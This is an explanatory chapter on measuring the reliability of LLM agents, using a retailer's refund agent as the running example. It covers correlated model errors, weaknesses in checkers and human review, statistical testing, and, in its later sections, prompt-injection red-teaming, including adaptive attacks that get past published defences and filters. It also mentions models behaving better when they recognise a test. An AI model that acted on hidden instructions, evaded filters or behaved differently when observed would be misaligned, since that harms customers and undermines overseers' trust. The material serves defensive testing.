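In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one data set to compare 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random errors would have matched 33 percent of the time, since each question had three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random errors.

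Models from the same company made more similar errors, but using models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although neither company has publicly described a connection between the two models.

More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion after analysing more than 130 models, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs*. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the strongest models failed in the most distinctive ways. However, Kim and colleagues counted matching wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test. It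 is therefore unclear whether better models will make voting more or less useful. The models in all these studies are also older than the best ones available in late 2026.

Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were later known, and the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation would appear among any sensible forecasters, because they are all wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

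A voting system can miss an error when several models give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models are wrong about a returns period. If one answers 14 days and the other 60, the program detects the disagreement and can refer the question to an employee. If both answer 14 days, the program treats that wrong answer as the majority answer.

### One model checking another

A checking model will miss the errors that it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues showed this by marking other models against the answers of one model, the judge. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. More accurate models scored too low because their right answers were marked wrong whenever the judge had got the question wrong.

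Asking the same model again is cheaper than using a second one, and some systems accept an answer if it stays the same over several attempts. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question 15 more times, with some randomness, and separated errors that varied from errors that came back every time. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than small models, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. A detection method based on consistency found the repeated errors about as well as guessing would, and sometimes worse.

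A different model can help with these errors. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions to which one Qwen model always gave the same wrong answer. They used open questions and included those that the Llama model answered correctly. The 60 percent that Kim and colleagues report is not directly comparable, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from. A second model from another family may therefore catch many of the agent's errors but still repeat a considerable share of those it misses.

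The checker will also flag correct answers. Suppose it catches 70 of the retailer's 100 wrong answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 4,900 correct ones. Employees then receive 315 flagged conversations a month, and 245 of those contain correct answers. After a few weeks, they may start to approve flagged answers without reading them.

Disagreement between models is often useful even if nobody knows which one is right. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red whenever the results differed. The retailer can instead pass the conversation to an employee when its models disagree. If two models each err independently in 2 percent of conversations, they disagree in about 196 conversations a month and are both wrong in 2. If they share half their errors and give the same wrong answer each time,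 they disagree in only 100 conversations and 50 wrong answers go out. A low number of disagreements therefore doesn't necessarily mean that few wrong answers go out. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an article on AI in public services, similarly cautions about its own experiment that agreement among versions of one model family is not independent evidence.

What the retailer tells the checker about the agent can also affect how well it checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which prompted models, not people, reviewed draft briefs, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewing model looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions put the rate at 3 percent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.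 Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error. A checker's instructions should therefore require it to compare each refund with the order record, and should not describe the agent as reliable.

### People as the second check

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, 74 percent of which depended mainly on human evaluation. An employee of the retailer can ring the warehouse, ask to see a photograph of the dent, and notice that something is odd even if no rule covers it. But human review is expensive. At two minutes each, reviewing 5,000 conversations a month would take about 167 hours, roughly a full-time job.

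The main weakness of human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

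Training does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones, although consulting the suggestions was optional and about 30 percent of the physicians did not do so.

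*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research showing that people also defer more when an answer is hard to check. It reports that explanations from the AI do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct advice made correct decisions far more likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no AI. This is a reason for the retailer to show the employee the order record next to the agent's decision. A persuasive argument from the agent for the refund may do more harm than good.

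The retailer probably can't tell from these experiments how many errors its own staff would miss. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Evidence from real clinics is less alarming. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors' notes from consultations with a chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from notes from consultations without it, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying. But comparing notes does not show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

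The experiments may be too optimistic in another respect. In some experiments, between a third and a half of the AI's suggestions were wrong, while the retailer's agent is wrong in 2 percent of conversations. An employee might approve 49 good answers before seeing a bad one, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

People also stop reading approval requests when they come too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that human review had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit,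 fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A good approval screen for the retailer would state that approving the request will send 180 euros to a bank account that does not appear on the order.

It makes sense, then, to send people fewer cases and choose them better. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 29.6 percent of its cases and the other 39.2 percent. For the retailer, that would mean reviewing 1,480 conversations a month instead of 1,960. Presumably the system that needed less review gave clearer signs of when it was likely to be wrong, which is worth testing before choosing a model.

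Second models can signal when an answer may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three models of different families. Graders who didn't know which physicians had received this help scored that group's reasoning significantly higher. The physicians got both aids together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score. It is still some of the best evidence that models and people can work well as successive checks.

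### Whether more checks can make a system less safe

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan of Stanford University warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. All three parts of his argument apply to software and office work.

Extra components can introduce new common-mode failures. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains this with aircraft engines. Adding an engine makes it less likely that all the engines stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the aircraft. Similarly, hiring another guard could bring in an attacker's accomplice. For the retailer, a third model's provider might leak customer data, or the program that counts the votes might have a fault.

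People also work less carefully when they know that others are checking the same thing. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that nobody noticed the mistake partly because the group was so large, although that is hard to prove from a single crash. The retailer's employee may likewise assume that a second model would have caught any serious mistake.

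The last part of the argument is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take bigger risks. For example, a manager who has paid for three checks may raise the agent's refund limit from 200 euros to 500. Norman adds that conscientious employees will get round any check that stops them from doing their work, as people do when they prop open a locked door.

Replying in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepts that extra guards affect each other's performance but points out that nobody has measured by how much. The benefit of adding guards depends heavily on what one assumes about this effect. Applied to the retailer, Bunn's example begins with one reviewer who catches 75 of the 100 wrong answers. If each additional reviewer lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points, as in Sagan's model, two reviewers catch 84, three catch 83, four catch 76 and six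 catch none. If each additional reviewer instead lowers everyone's rate by 15 percent of its current value, two catch 87, three catch 90 and four catch 92. Both versions optimistically assume that reviewers miss errors independently of one another.

Bunn considers the second version more plausible, because organisations with long experience of guarding dangerous sites employ many guards. Extra people can also make each other more effective, for example by allowing a rule that nobody handles a critical task alone. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode failures made security fall as guards were added, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did no harm by itself but left the system more vulnerable to a common-mode failure. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but its assumptions come from Sagan, so it can't show how strong the effects are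 in practice.

Even with Sagan's pessimistic figures, two reviewers are better than one. The case for a third or fourth is much weaker, and the money would probably be better spent on a different kind of check, such as a rule that compares each refund with the order.

Bunn recommends measuring how well guards perform by having mock attackers try to get past them. The retailer could similarly slip a few wrong refund decisions into the approval queue each month, with the payments blocked behind the scenes, and count how many of those decisions its employees reject. *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are, so the retailer should also have someone recheck some of the real decisions its employees approved.

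## Estimating the failure rate from a limited number of tests

With its backups and checks in place, the retailer can measure how often the whole system still fails. If it runs 300 test conversations and none goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. The result is even weaker evidence if the test conversations differ from real ones, or if whoever marks the answers makes mistakes.

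### Building the test set

The best source of ordinary test cases is the retailer's own correspondence. Before launch, it can draw 300 e-mails at random from those its employees have answered and remove the names. An employee who picked "typical" e-mails by hand would probably leave out the muddled ones. The agent also needs a copy of the order database as it stood when each customer wrote, and a dummy refund function that records payments without making them.

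OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the same idea on a much larger scale. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Its forecasts of how often undesirable behaviour would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Realistic cases also help because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, but almost 100 percent of the cases in conventional test sets.

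A random sample of 300 e-mails will probably not include one about a smoking dryer. The retailer therefore needs a second set of difficult cases, written from its list of failure modes, and should report the two failure rates separately. If the agent fails on 1 percent of ordinary cases and 10 percent of difficult ones, a test set with equal numbers of both gives a failure rate of 5.5 percent. But if only one real conversation in 20 is difficult, the failure rate in use is 1.45 percent.

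Test cases can be wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a set of questions that are easy for people, starting with 315 groups of closely related questions. They dropped 64 groups because fewer than three in four people could answer the group's sample question, and another 115 after a review found faults such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. The retailer should have two employees independently use the returns policy to answer each case, and rewrite or discard any case they disagree on.

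### Deciding in advance what counts as a failure

Somebody should write down the acceptable outcomes for each test case before the agent runs, because people who set the standard after reading the answers are likely to excuse answers that are almost right. If the case is about a damaged toaster, the acceptable outcomes might be refunding 80 euros to the original card or passing the case to an employee, and anything else would be a failure.

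The definition of failure can change the result considerably. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals and answers that hit the length limit as failures. On their strictest measure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0 percent, but it would have scored 67.4 percent if they had counted those responses as correct. The retailer must similarly decide whether the agent has failed when it passes an easy question to an employee, which wastes time but harms nobody.

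### Running each case several times

Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, running each test case once may miss an occasional failure. Kelly and colleagues ran each of their 544 questions six times on 18 models. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. But their average fell to 86 percent when success required correct answers on four tries at each of four related questions, 16 answers in all.

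To calculate this, the researchers first took each question separately. If c of the six runs were correct, the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. A model that is right five times out of six scores 5 ÷ 15, or one third, although its accuracy on a single try is 83 percent. Multiplying the scores for the four related questions gives the score for the group.

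Part of the drop to 86 percent occurs because one wrong answer among 16 makes the whole group count as a failure. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a single-try accuracy of 97.8 percent. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, about 70 percent of groups would have been free of errors. The actual figure was 92.4 percent, because the model failed the same few questions nearly every time. Repeated runs help the retailer distinguish occasional errors from those that recur every time, which need a change to the instructions, the data or the model.

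Wording also mattered. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four questions, so the retailer should test important requests in several wordings. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the retailer should not read the 86 percent as an everyday success rate. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, so retailers should be careful about using agents to judge photographs of dents.

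### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails in a share p of conversations and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

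p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 500 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the tests can't show that. Reducing the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many tests, and 30,000 tests would match the number of conversations the retailer has in six months.

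If 6 of the 300 tests fail, the observed failure rate is 2 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.3 percent. If the true rate were at the lower end, six or more failures would occur in only 2.5 percent of such test rounds. If it were at the upper end, six or fewer would be equally unlikely. The retailer should therefore expect roughly 35 to 215 failures a month.

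For the same reason, a small difference in failure counts between two versions of the agent is weak evidence that one is more reliable. Suppose the old version fails 6 of 300 tests and the new one fails 3. If the two were equally reliable, chance alone would split the nine failures at least this unevenly about half the time.

After correcting the six failures, the retailer needs a clean result on 300 new cases to justify the 1 percent bound. Passing the original 300 cases would show only that the corrections worked on those cases, because the agent has been adjusted to pass them.

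### What breaks the calculation

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that any prediction from testing requires test cases that statistically represent real use, and point out that the same program can be much less reliable for one user than for another. Old e-mails to the retailer's staff may differ from what customers write to an AI agent, and a sample from spring will contain few questions about Christmas deliveries. OpenAI found that using its most recent conversations reduced the error caused by such differences.

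Near-duplicate cases make a test set look larger than it is. If an employee writes 30 e-mails and a language model rewords each one ten times, the retailer has 300 cases but not 300 independent tests. A common approximation for the number of independent tests is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of cases in each group and r measures how strongly failures within a group go together, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for cases that always pass or fail together. For the 12 best models, Kelly and colleagues measured values of r between 0.09 and 0.20. At 0.20, the retailer's 300 cases are worth about 107 independent tests, and a clean result gives a bound of 2.8 percent instead of 1 percent. If the reworded e-mails all pass or fail together, the bound is 10 percent. Running 50 cases six times each doesn't produce 300 independent tests either.

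The grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an output is a failure) also makes mistakes. Suppose the agent fails in 1 percent of conversations, and the grader correctly judges 95 percent of failed conversations and 95 percent of good ones. Of 10,000 conversations, 100 are failures, and the grader flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. The failure rate therefore appears to be 5.9 percent, and about 84 percent of the 590 flagged conversations are false alarms.

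A statistician can correct for this if the grader's error rates are known, but a small error in those rates can change the result considerably. If the grader actually flags 5.5 percent of good answers instead of 5 percent, the same 590 flags imply a true failure rate of about 0.45 percent. Having an employee recheck every flagged answer is safer. A round of 300 tests would produce about 18 flagged answers, which would take less than an hour to recheck at two or three minutes each.

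Missed failures are harder to find because nobody looks at answers the grader has passed. With 300 clean tests, a grader that catches only 70 percent of failures raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.4 percent. The employee should also read a random sample of passed answers.

Replacing the model with a human grader may not solve the problem. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 people graded computing students' work with the same marking guide. They hardly agreed with one another, and they were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. Model graders can do well on questions with short, definite answers. When Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers their grader marked wrong, it flagged only about 3 percent as possibly correct, though they did not run the same check on answers marked right. For refunds, the retailer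 can avoid most of this uncertainty by having ordinary code compare the amount in the payment log with the correct amount.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations will probably not appear in 3,000 tests. Even OpenAI, which replayed conversations from a collection of about 1.3 million, does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes an attempt to estimate such risks from tests in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

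A single run either fails or doesn't, but running the same input many times gives a probability of failure. An e-mail that causes a wrong refund once in 1,000 runs is a greater risk than one that does so once in a million. As the number of inputs grows, the highest failure probability among them rises, and the researchers looked for a pattern in how fast it rises.

The pattern comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel shape, one of the three. They converted each input's failure probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of inputs.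 If the assumption holds, the points lie close to a straight line. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of inputs.

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose one test e-mail in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of e-mails. One e-mail in 10,000 should therefore have a failure probability of at least 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6 percent, and one in 100,000 should reach about 2 percent.

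Jones and colleagues tested the method with questions meant to make Claude models give instructions for producing 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time. The average error on the worst question was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

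These forecasts assume that the questions in use come from the same source as the test questions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They show that forecasts can be too low when real use includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test set lacks. If none of the retailer's test e-mails mentions a smell of gas, extrapolating from questions about delivery dates will not reveal how the agent handles an e-mail that does.

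Schwarzer and Niekum suggest retraining the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, which a retailer that rents its model usually can't do. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also needs access to the model's internals. The researchers alter a copy of the model to make it give harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one version of a question is a poor guide to the probability for another.

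*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a step-by-step way to estimate the chance of a rare failure from outside the model. If one prompt in ten produces an unusually long answer, and one in ten of those produces a much longer one, the chance of the much longer answer is 1 in 100. Further steps reach rarer behaviour, and the researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations. But a program generates the prompts from a mathematical formula, and the researchers warn that the results do not estimate how often a failure occurs in real use; they are better suited to comparing models.

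The retailer could in principle use the method of Jones and colleagues by running 1,000 test e-mails 100 times each. That would be 100,000 conversations, as many as it normally handles in 20 months, and the forecast might still be wrong by a factor of ten or more. At present these methods make more sense for providers.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers reached a similar limit with conventional software in the early 1990s. Aircraft designers wanted critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average wait would be more than a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

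Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what a period without failures tells someone who starts with no opinion about the system. After a clean period of length t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t without a failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When the two periods are equal, the chance is one half. After 300 clean tests, the retailer has an even chance of getting through the next 300 conversations, less than two days of traffic, without a failure. Its chance of getting through a month of 5,000 conversations is about 6 percent.

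Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the frequent ones show up first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A developer's good track record is encouraging, but it can't support a claim of a one-in-a-billion failure rate. If the developer's last ten systems all met their reliability target, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so.

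The argument has limits. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and can be tested much faster than they run in use. The retailer's agent is such a system, since it handles about 170 conversations a day and a computer can run many test conversations at once. But bounding its failure rate at one in a million would take three million tests without a failure, and the retailer could not supply that many realistic, independent cases or check the results.

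The retailer can learn much more about a specific, known danger by testing that situation directly. Suppose five customers a year report a smoking appliance. If the agent correctly passes on 300 different test reports of smoking appliances, the retailer can estimate by the rule of three that it would miss at most about 1 percent of such reports, or one every 20 years. Supporting the same claim with randomly chosen conversations would take about 3.6 million tests without a failure. The estimate from direct testing depends on the 300 reports resembling what worried customers actually write.

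## Adversarial testing with measured attacks

A random sample of old e-mails shows how well the agent handles customers. But an attacker writes e-mails to make the agent fail, and reuses the ones that work. To measure that danger, the retailer has to run repeatable attacks on its own agent and count the results. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. This rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker gets, because an agent that resists 98 e-mails out of 100 may still pay someone who sends all 100.

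### Setting up the test

The tester first writes down the attacker's goal, precisely enough for a program to check whether an attack achieved it. "Send money to a bank account that is not on the order" and "get another customer's address into a reply" are usable goals, while "make the agent misbehave" is too vague. The retailer can take more goals from its list of failure modes.

The tester also has to decide what the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who can inspect the model's internals, those who see the scores it gives each candidate token, and those who see only its finished output. Someone who e-mails the retailer sees only the agent's replies. It is still sensible to assume, as security engineers normally do, that this person knows how the agent's defences work, because a defence that depends on secrecy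 stops working when the secret gets out.

The tester has to partly guess how many attempts to allow. The retailer could block a sender after ten suspicious messages, but an attacker can get a new e-mail address for free. The tester should report the chosen number with the result, as in "2 percent on one attempt, 16 percent within 15".

The attacks should run against a copy of the whole system, with the real instructions and filters but invented customers and the dummy refund function. Testing the model alone would miss the protection and the weaknesses that the other parts add. Each attack should arrive inside an ordinary job, such as a command hidden in a complaint about a late fridge. The tester resets the database before each attack so that earlier ones cannot affect it.

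Grading should be based on what the agent did, as shown in the payment log, because the agent may write a refusal after it has already paid. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that hidden instructions can aim at anything the user did not want, so no single grader covers them all. The retailer needs a small check for each goal, such as one that searches every reply for a fake customer address planted in the database. Using a model as the grader is risky here because text that fools the agent may also fool the grader. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

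If the agent orders a payment to a stranger and the payment service rejects it, both the model's failure and the system's success in blocking the payment are worth recording. If a retailer's model fails often but no money is lost, the retailer is relying entirely on the payment service's rule, and should know that before anyone relaxes it.

An agent that ignored every e-mail would score perfectly, so the tester must also count how many ordinary requests the agent still handles. Some of these requests should look suspicious but be innocent, such as a customer asking for a refund to a new bank account because the old one is closed.

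Suppose 10 of 500 attacks succeed. The retailer could add a sentence to the agent's instructions that stops those 10, but a new one might work the next day. If the payment service sends refunds only to the original card, every attempt to redirect money fails, whatever its wording. The tester then runs all 500 attacks again, along with new ones aimed at the repair. Programmers use the term "regression test" for a stored test that they rerun after every change to check whether something that used to work has broken.

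### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack set is a stored collection of attacks, often ones that worked on earlier models. It takes little effort to run and allows a fair comparison between last month's agent and this month's. If all 500 e-mails in a set fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent on the attack success rate, but this bound applies only to e-mails like those 500, not to an attacker who reads the agent's reply and tries something else.

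An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. A person can adapt attacks by hand, or a program can do it by repeatedly generating attacks, scoring how close each came to the goal, and varying the best ones. Language models now often write these variations. They can also write a large fixed set of attacks all at once, so attacks that a vendor describes as "AI-generated" may not be adaptive.

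Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Some of the defences only change what the model reads, either by marking which text is trustworthy or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. A standard set of fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent against these defences, but an automated search that adapted its attacks succeeded above 95 percent of the time against both. Training a model on known attacks did no better. The success rate against one such model rose from 2 percent to 96 percent when the attacks adapted.

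The team also tested four filters, separate models that try to recognise an attack before it does harm. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent of the time. Making the filters stricter would have blocked more harmless messages, because many successful attacks looked like routine office text. Using several filters together did not solve the problem either, which fits the evidence that separate checks tend to miss the same things.

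The test conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and a search program that received the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger sending e-mails would not see. The researchers still consider filters useful against careless attackers. All 12 defences are meant to stop the model from being fooled or to detect that it has been. None of them limits what a fooled model can do, so the results are, if anything, a reason to rely more on limits such as a refund cap or a rule about the original card.

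Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust. It can only show that testers tried as hard as possible to break the defence and failed. The retailer can therefore learn little from a low success rate if the attacks were weak.

### What the open tools do

Several open-source tools save a tester from writing everything from scratch.

| Tool | What it does | Where it falls short for the retailer |
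|---|---|---|
| garak, from the chip maker Nvidia | Sends a large library of known attacks to a model and scans the replies for signs of failure | Looks mainly at text, so it would not notice a refund |
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | Supplies building blocks for attacks, including ones in which one model attacks another over several turns | Needs a programmer to put the blocks together |
| Promptfoo | Generates attacks from a description of the application, runs them and grades the results, and can do so after every change | A model often does the grading, so somebody should check it |
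| AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere | Simulates an office with e-mail, banking and other tools, and checks both whether the agent did its job and whether the attacker got their way | The office is not the retailer's, and the standard attacks are fixed |
| Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute | Runs tests that somebody has written, in isolation if necessary, and records each step | Supplies the framework, while the retailer must supply its own cases |

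AgentDojo shows that a tool's results depend on how people use it. The fixed attacks that succeeded 1 or 2 percent of the time came from AgentDojo, and Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 95 percent in the same simulated office by adapting the attacks. A retailer that runs any of these tools with the standard settings and gets a clean report has mostly learned that its system resists attacks that are already public.

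If an agent can do only one really dangerous thing, the choice of testing tool probably matters less than how the test checks the result. A short script that sends e-mails to the test copy and reads the payment log would give the retailer a more relevant result than a scanner that grades only what the agent writes.

### Why the number of attempts matters

The calculation behind the rule of three also gives an attacker's chances. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

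1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 2 percent, an attacker has a 26 percent chance within 15 attempts and an 87 percent chance within 100.

The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, with attacks that expert testers had refined in a public competition and that had worked on several models. The formula overestimates the attack success rates reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, especially for 100 attempts.

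| Attempts | Success if attempts were independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The attempts were evidently not independent. Some situations are harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one and will probably fail again. A simple model reproduces the figures. Suppose 37 percent of the situations are immune, and in the other 63 percent each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success. The average success rate is then 4.7 percent on one attempt (0.63 × 7.5), 34 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. Other mixtures would fit too, and attacks might succeed even in the "immune" situations after 10,000 attempts. But whenever situations differ in difficulty and attempts are otherwise independent, the formula overestimates the average success rate over repeated attempts.

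A low average success rate can hide one goal that attackers reach easily. Suppose the retailer tests five goals with 100 e-mails each, and 10 of the 500 succeed. If the successes are spread evenly, an attacker has a 26 percent chance of reaching any given goal within 15 attempts. If all ten successes concern one goal, the average chance over the five goals is only 16 percent, but the chance for that one goal is 79 percent. An attacker who wants money will look for the weakest goal. The retailer should therefore report the rate for each goal separately and repair the worst first.

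The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure gets better. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, three leading models attacked three others in 21 scenarios. The attacking model received each reply and could change its approach, while the defending model had no record of earlier rounds. In the first round, 0 to 1 percent of attacks succeeded, and within 15 rounds 8.3 to 19.0 percent did.

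Some of that rise would occur without learning, because a 1 percent chance of success per round adds up to 14 percent over 15 independent rounds. Still, a tester who stopped after one round would have judged all three tested models almost perfectly safe. The three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone.

### Published figures for recent models

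AI companies now publish some of these measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026, uses a newer benchmark from Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI companies. It contains 28 scenarios in which an agent reads hidden instructions that try to make it leak data, destroy files or move money. The 1,130 attacks are again ones that had worked on several models. Anthropic reports these results, to which the last column adds the formula's prediction:

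| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15 if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

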